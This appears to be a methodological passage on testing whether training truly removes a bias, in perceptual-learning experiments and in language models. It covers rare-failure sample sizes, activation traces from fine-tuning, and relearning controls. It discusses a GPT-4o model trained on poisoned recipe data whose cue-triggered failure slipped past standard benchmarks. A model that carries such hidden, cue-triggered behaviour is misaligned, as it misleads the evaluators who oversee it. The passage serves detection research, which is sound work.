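A statistically significant drop in error on the trained input and a non-significant drop on the untrained one do not establish that learning is specific, though researchers often conclude that it is. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* illustrates the problem with two experiments. One finds a significant effect of 25 and the other a non-significant effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The difference between the effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14,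 so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The problem also affects results well away from the usual 5% limit. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = .005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, with p = .2, which most would dismiss. If these came from two identical experiments, the results would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

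The mistake is common. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 papers from five leading journals. Of these, 157 compared two effects in a way that could lead to the mistake, and 79 made it. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought a proper test would still have supported the claim in about a third of those 79 cases. In the rest, the mistake might have had serious consequences.

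*Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* shows how misleading the comparison can be. Two groups practised judging tilt at one orientation, and one of them also saw flickering noise in separate blocks.

| Group | Gain at trained orientation | Gain at untrained orientation | p for the untrained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 42.1% | 11.8% | .030 |
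| Practice and noise | 46.7% | 13.4% | .16 |

When the researchers compared the groups directly, the two did not differ reliably in how much learning transferred, and both gained reliably less at the untrained orientation than at the trained one. The p-values for each group alone would suggest that learning transferred only in the first group, although the second gained slightly more. The second group's gains varied more between people, partly because one person showed complete transfer.

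An experimenter can test for specificity by subtracting each person's change on the untrained input from their change on the trained one, then checking whether the average difference is reliably above zero. Jeong and colleagues' result for the mirrored surround only just passed such a test, although their separate p-values for the two surrounds were far apart.

This test needs more people than a test of the training effect alone. If the untrained bias falls half as much as the trained one, the difference between the two falls is half as large as the fall in the trained bias. If the two changes also vary equally and independently between people, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. Detecting the difference then takes (2√2)² = 8 times as many people as detecting the fall in the trained bias. Few of the illusion experiments had more than 20 people in a group.

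Comparing raw reductions in bias can also mislead when the biases start at different sizes. If training halves a bias of 4 degrees and a bias of 2 degrees, the reductions differ by 1 degree even though the correction carried over fully in proportion. *Feature reliability determines specificity and transfer of perceptual learning in orientation search* reduced this problem by training two groups on opposite conditions. Before and after training, it compared the groups on the same condition, which one group trained on and the other did not.

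A non-significant difference does not establish complete transfer either. In the group that saw noise, the 95% range for the transfer index was −0.31 to 0.79, which excludes complete transfer but allows anything from a moderate reversal to a large benefit.

### How many answers a rare failure needs

A language model may fail so rarely that a test of ordinary size finds nothing. If each answer is a failure with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05:

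n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A test needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure if the failure rate is 0.41%, as it was for GPT-4o in the code format after retraining. At 0.04%, it needs about 7,500. For a small failure rate p, the number needed is about 3 / p. A test of 800 answers with no failures is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.37%.

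Seeing one failure also takes far fewer answers than showing that a cue affects the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 0.41% and 0.04%, a researcher needs roughly 2,600 answers with the cue and as many without it.

These figures treat all prompts alike, but some prompts are much more likely than others to bring out a failure. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the researchers therefore estimate a separate probability pᵢ for each prompt. If a model answers n prompts once each,

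chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues use the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to extrapolate how risky the worst prompt in a larger set will be. In 86% of their forecasts about misuse, they used 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten. A developer can therefore learn something about failures that have not yet happened. But Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use.

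If the failure needs a cue that the test prompts lack, pᵢ is zero or nearly zero for all of them, so adding more such prompts does little or nothing to raise the chance of seeing a failure. Dubiński and colleagues tested the GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and it did as well as the original model. Neither TruthfulQA nor the eight plain questions mentioned fish, and neither revealed the problem.

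Suppose a cue causes a failure a quarter of the time but occurs in only one ordinary prompt in 100,000. A developer who samples ordinary prompts would need about 1.2 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. With the cue in every prompt, 11 answers would be enough. A limited number of answers is therefore better spread across many different topics, formats and system prompts, especially any that resemble the suspect training data.

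### Traces inside a network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, which may contain evidence of a bias that the test prompts do not bring out. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* with 33 language models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They fed ordinary web text to each model and to its original version, and averaged the difference in their activity over the first few tokens.

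The difference in activity reflected the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into words for a model trained on risky financial advice, they got terms such as "stocks", "options" and "investment". When they amplified the difference and added it to a model's activity, the model's answers to unrelated requests became more like its training data. A language model that had these results and could put up to five prompts to each pair of models identified at least the general subject or problem of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

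Finding information in a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it. Jain and colleagues could read the number of a's from the activity of models that no longer reported that number. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Minder and colleagues replaced only the part of each fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the trace, using the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. As a control, the researchers made the same replacement along other directions, each calculated as the difference in activity between two random points in a text. These replacements had little effect in the same two models, so disturbing the activity does not by itself explain the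 original effect. The third model, a Gemma model, became worse at predicting ordinary text after almost any replacement, so the trace's effect on its predictions of such text is unclear.

The intervention shows that the trace helped the models predict their training text. It does not show that the trace would cause a harmful answer, because the experiment measured only prediction, in models trained on false facts. To apply the method to a corrected bias, a researcher would remove the trace and measure the bias on untrained inputs. If the bias shrinks more than it does after control replacements, the trace contributes to it. If the bias stays the same, something else in the network may be producing it.

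Failing to find a trace is weak evidence that the bias was removed. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces shrank substantially, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data. The false facts also weakened in a Llama model, but they weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Broad fine-tuning on conversations left few or no traces. A correction made with varied conversations could therefore be hard to detect by this method, whether it removed the bias or only suppressed it.

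A method from September 2026 measures the direction of a bias more directly. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, compare how a model represents sentences about a social group with how it represents favourable and unfavourable sentences. Fine-tuning can rearrange a model's internal activity as a whole, so they describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. Then

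association = average distance to unfavourable sentences − average distance to favourable ones

shift = association in the fine-tuned model − association in the original

A negative shift means the group has moved towards the unfavourable sentences. The shift correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, fine-tuning method and benchmark. When used to detect models whose bias had increased, it scored between 0.65 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring the shift takes about three minutes per model.

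The correlation does not establish that the internal shift causes the biased output. Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on harmful data and another on harmless data, then blended the two versions in different proportions. Changing the proportion could change both the shift and the output without either affecting the other. The researchers leave the question of cause open and warn that a small shift is not evidence of safety. They also cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found that methods for removing gender bias from word representations could hide it from the usual measure while leaving it recoverable.

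### Relearning and the learner that never had the bias

Jain and colleagues retrained their models on the old task and found that the ability returned quickly. A bias could also return quickly, for at least two reasons. The network may have kept the bias, or it may have learned things in earlier training, such as the format of the questions, that make any similar habit easier to learn.

A matched learner that never had the bias can separate these explanations. The researcher starts from the same original model and gives it the same corrective training, but replaces the biased examples with neutral ones of the same kind and number. Both models then train on the biased examples. The following step counts are invented:

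| Model | Steps until the bias appears at full strength |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 |
| Never biased, with the same corrective training | 400 |
| Biased, then corrected | 300 |

The corrected model learns in 700 fewer steps than the original, but only 100 of those steps could reflect a stored bias, because the model that never had the bias also saves 600. The researcher would have to repeat the training several times to check that the 100-step difference was not due to chance. If the never-biased model had needed 950 steps, nearly all of the corrected model's savings would point to the earlier bias.

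The two models should also show the same bias when relearning begins. A corrected model that still gives the biased answer 3% of the time starts ahead of the control. A corrected model that never gives that answer may also start ahead if it assigns the answer a higher probability than the control does. Comparing these probabilities can reveal the difference.

Experiments with people use a similar control. In *Impact of Response Stimulus Interval on Transfer of Non-local Dependent Rules*, people who had practised sequences with one hidden rule responded faster and faster to sequences with another. They might have been applying what they had learned or learning the second rule from scratch. Control groups therefore started with the second rule, and reaction times in the matching control group of 12 people fell by a non-significant 2 milliseconds. The evidence for transfer is a significant change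 in one group and a non-significant change in the other, so the conclusion still needs a direct comparison between the two groups.

Even with a well-matched control, savings don't prove that the old bias survived, because people can learn faster from errors they have met before without having kept the old response. A third learner that acquired and lost a different bias of the same kind would show how much of the savings comes from earlier experience with such errors. For biases that everyone has, such as the tilt illusion, there may be no learner who never had the bias to use as a control. The same is true of a bias from pretraining, unless a developer can afford to train a second model without the source of the bias.

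### An order for a new case

The tests should run from those that disturb the learner least to those that disturb it most:

1. Before training, measure the signed bias on the inputs to be practised, on new and mirrored configurations, and on inputs that cause no bias. Keep a copy of the network, or recruit a group of people who will take the tests without training.
2. After training, test mirrored inputs and those that caused no bias. A few trials can expose a fixed shift.
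3. Test the new configurations, including weaker and stronger versions of the trained one. Calculate the transfer ratio only if the starting biases and the trained fall are clearly above zero, and test the difference between trained and untrained inputs directly.
4. Bring back features of the situation in which the learner acquired the bias, if anyone knows them. Retest people after a delay, and networks after unrelated fine-tuning. Choose the number of answers from the lowest failure rate that would matter.
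5. For a network, look for internal traces, and change any that appear to see whether the bias changes with them.
6. Measure relearning last, against a learner that never had the bias, because this test may restore the bias.

An experimenter can run each test on a fresh copy of a network, but people carry what they learn from one test into the next. With enough participants, the experimenter should give different tests to different groups. If the bias reliably appears in steps 2 to 4, training has not removed it, and the last two steps can help identify what survived.
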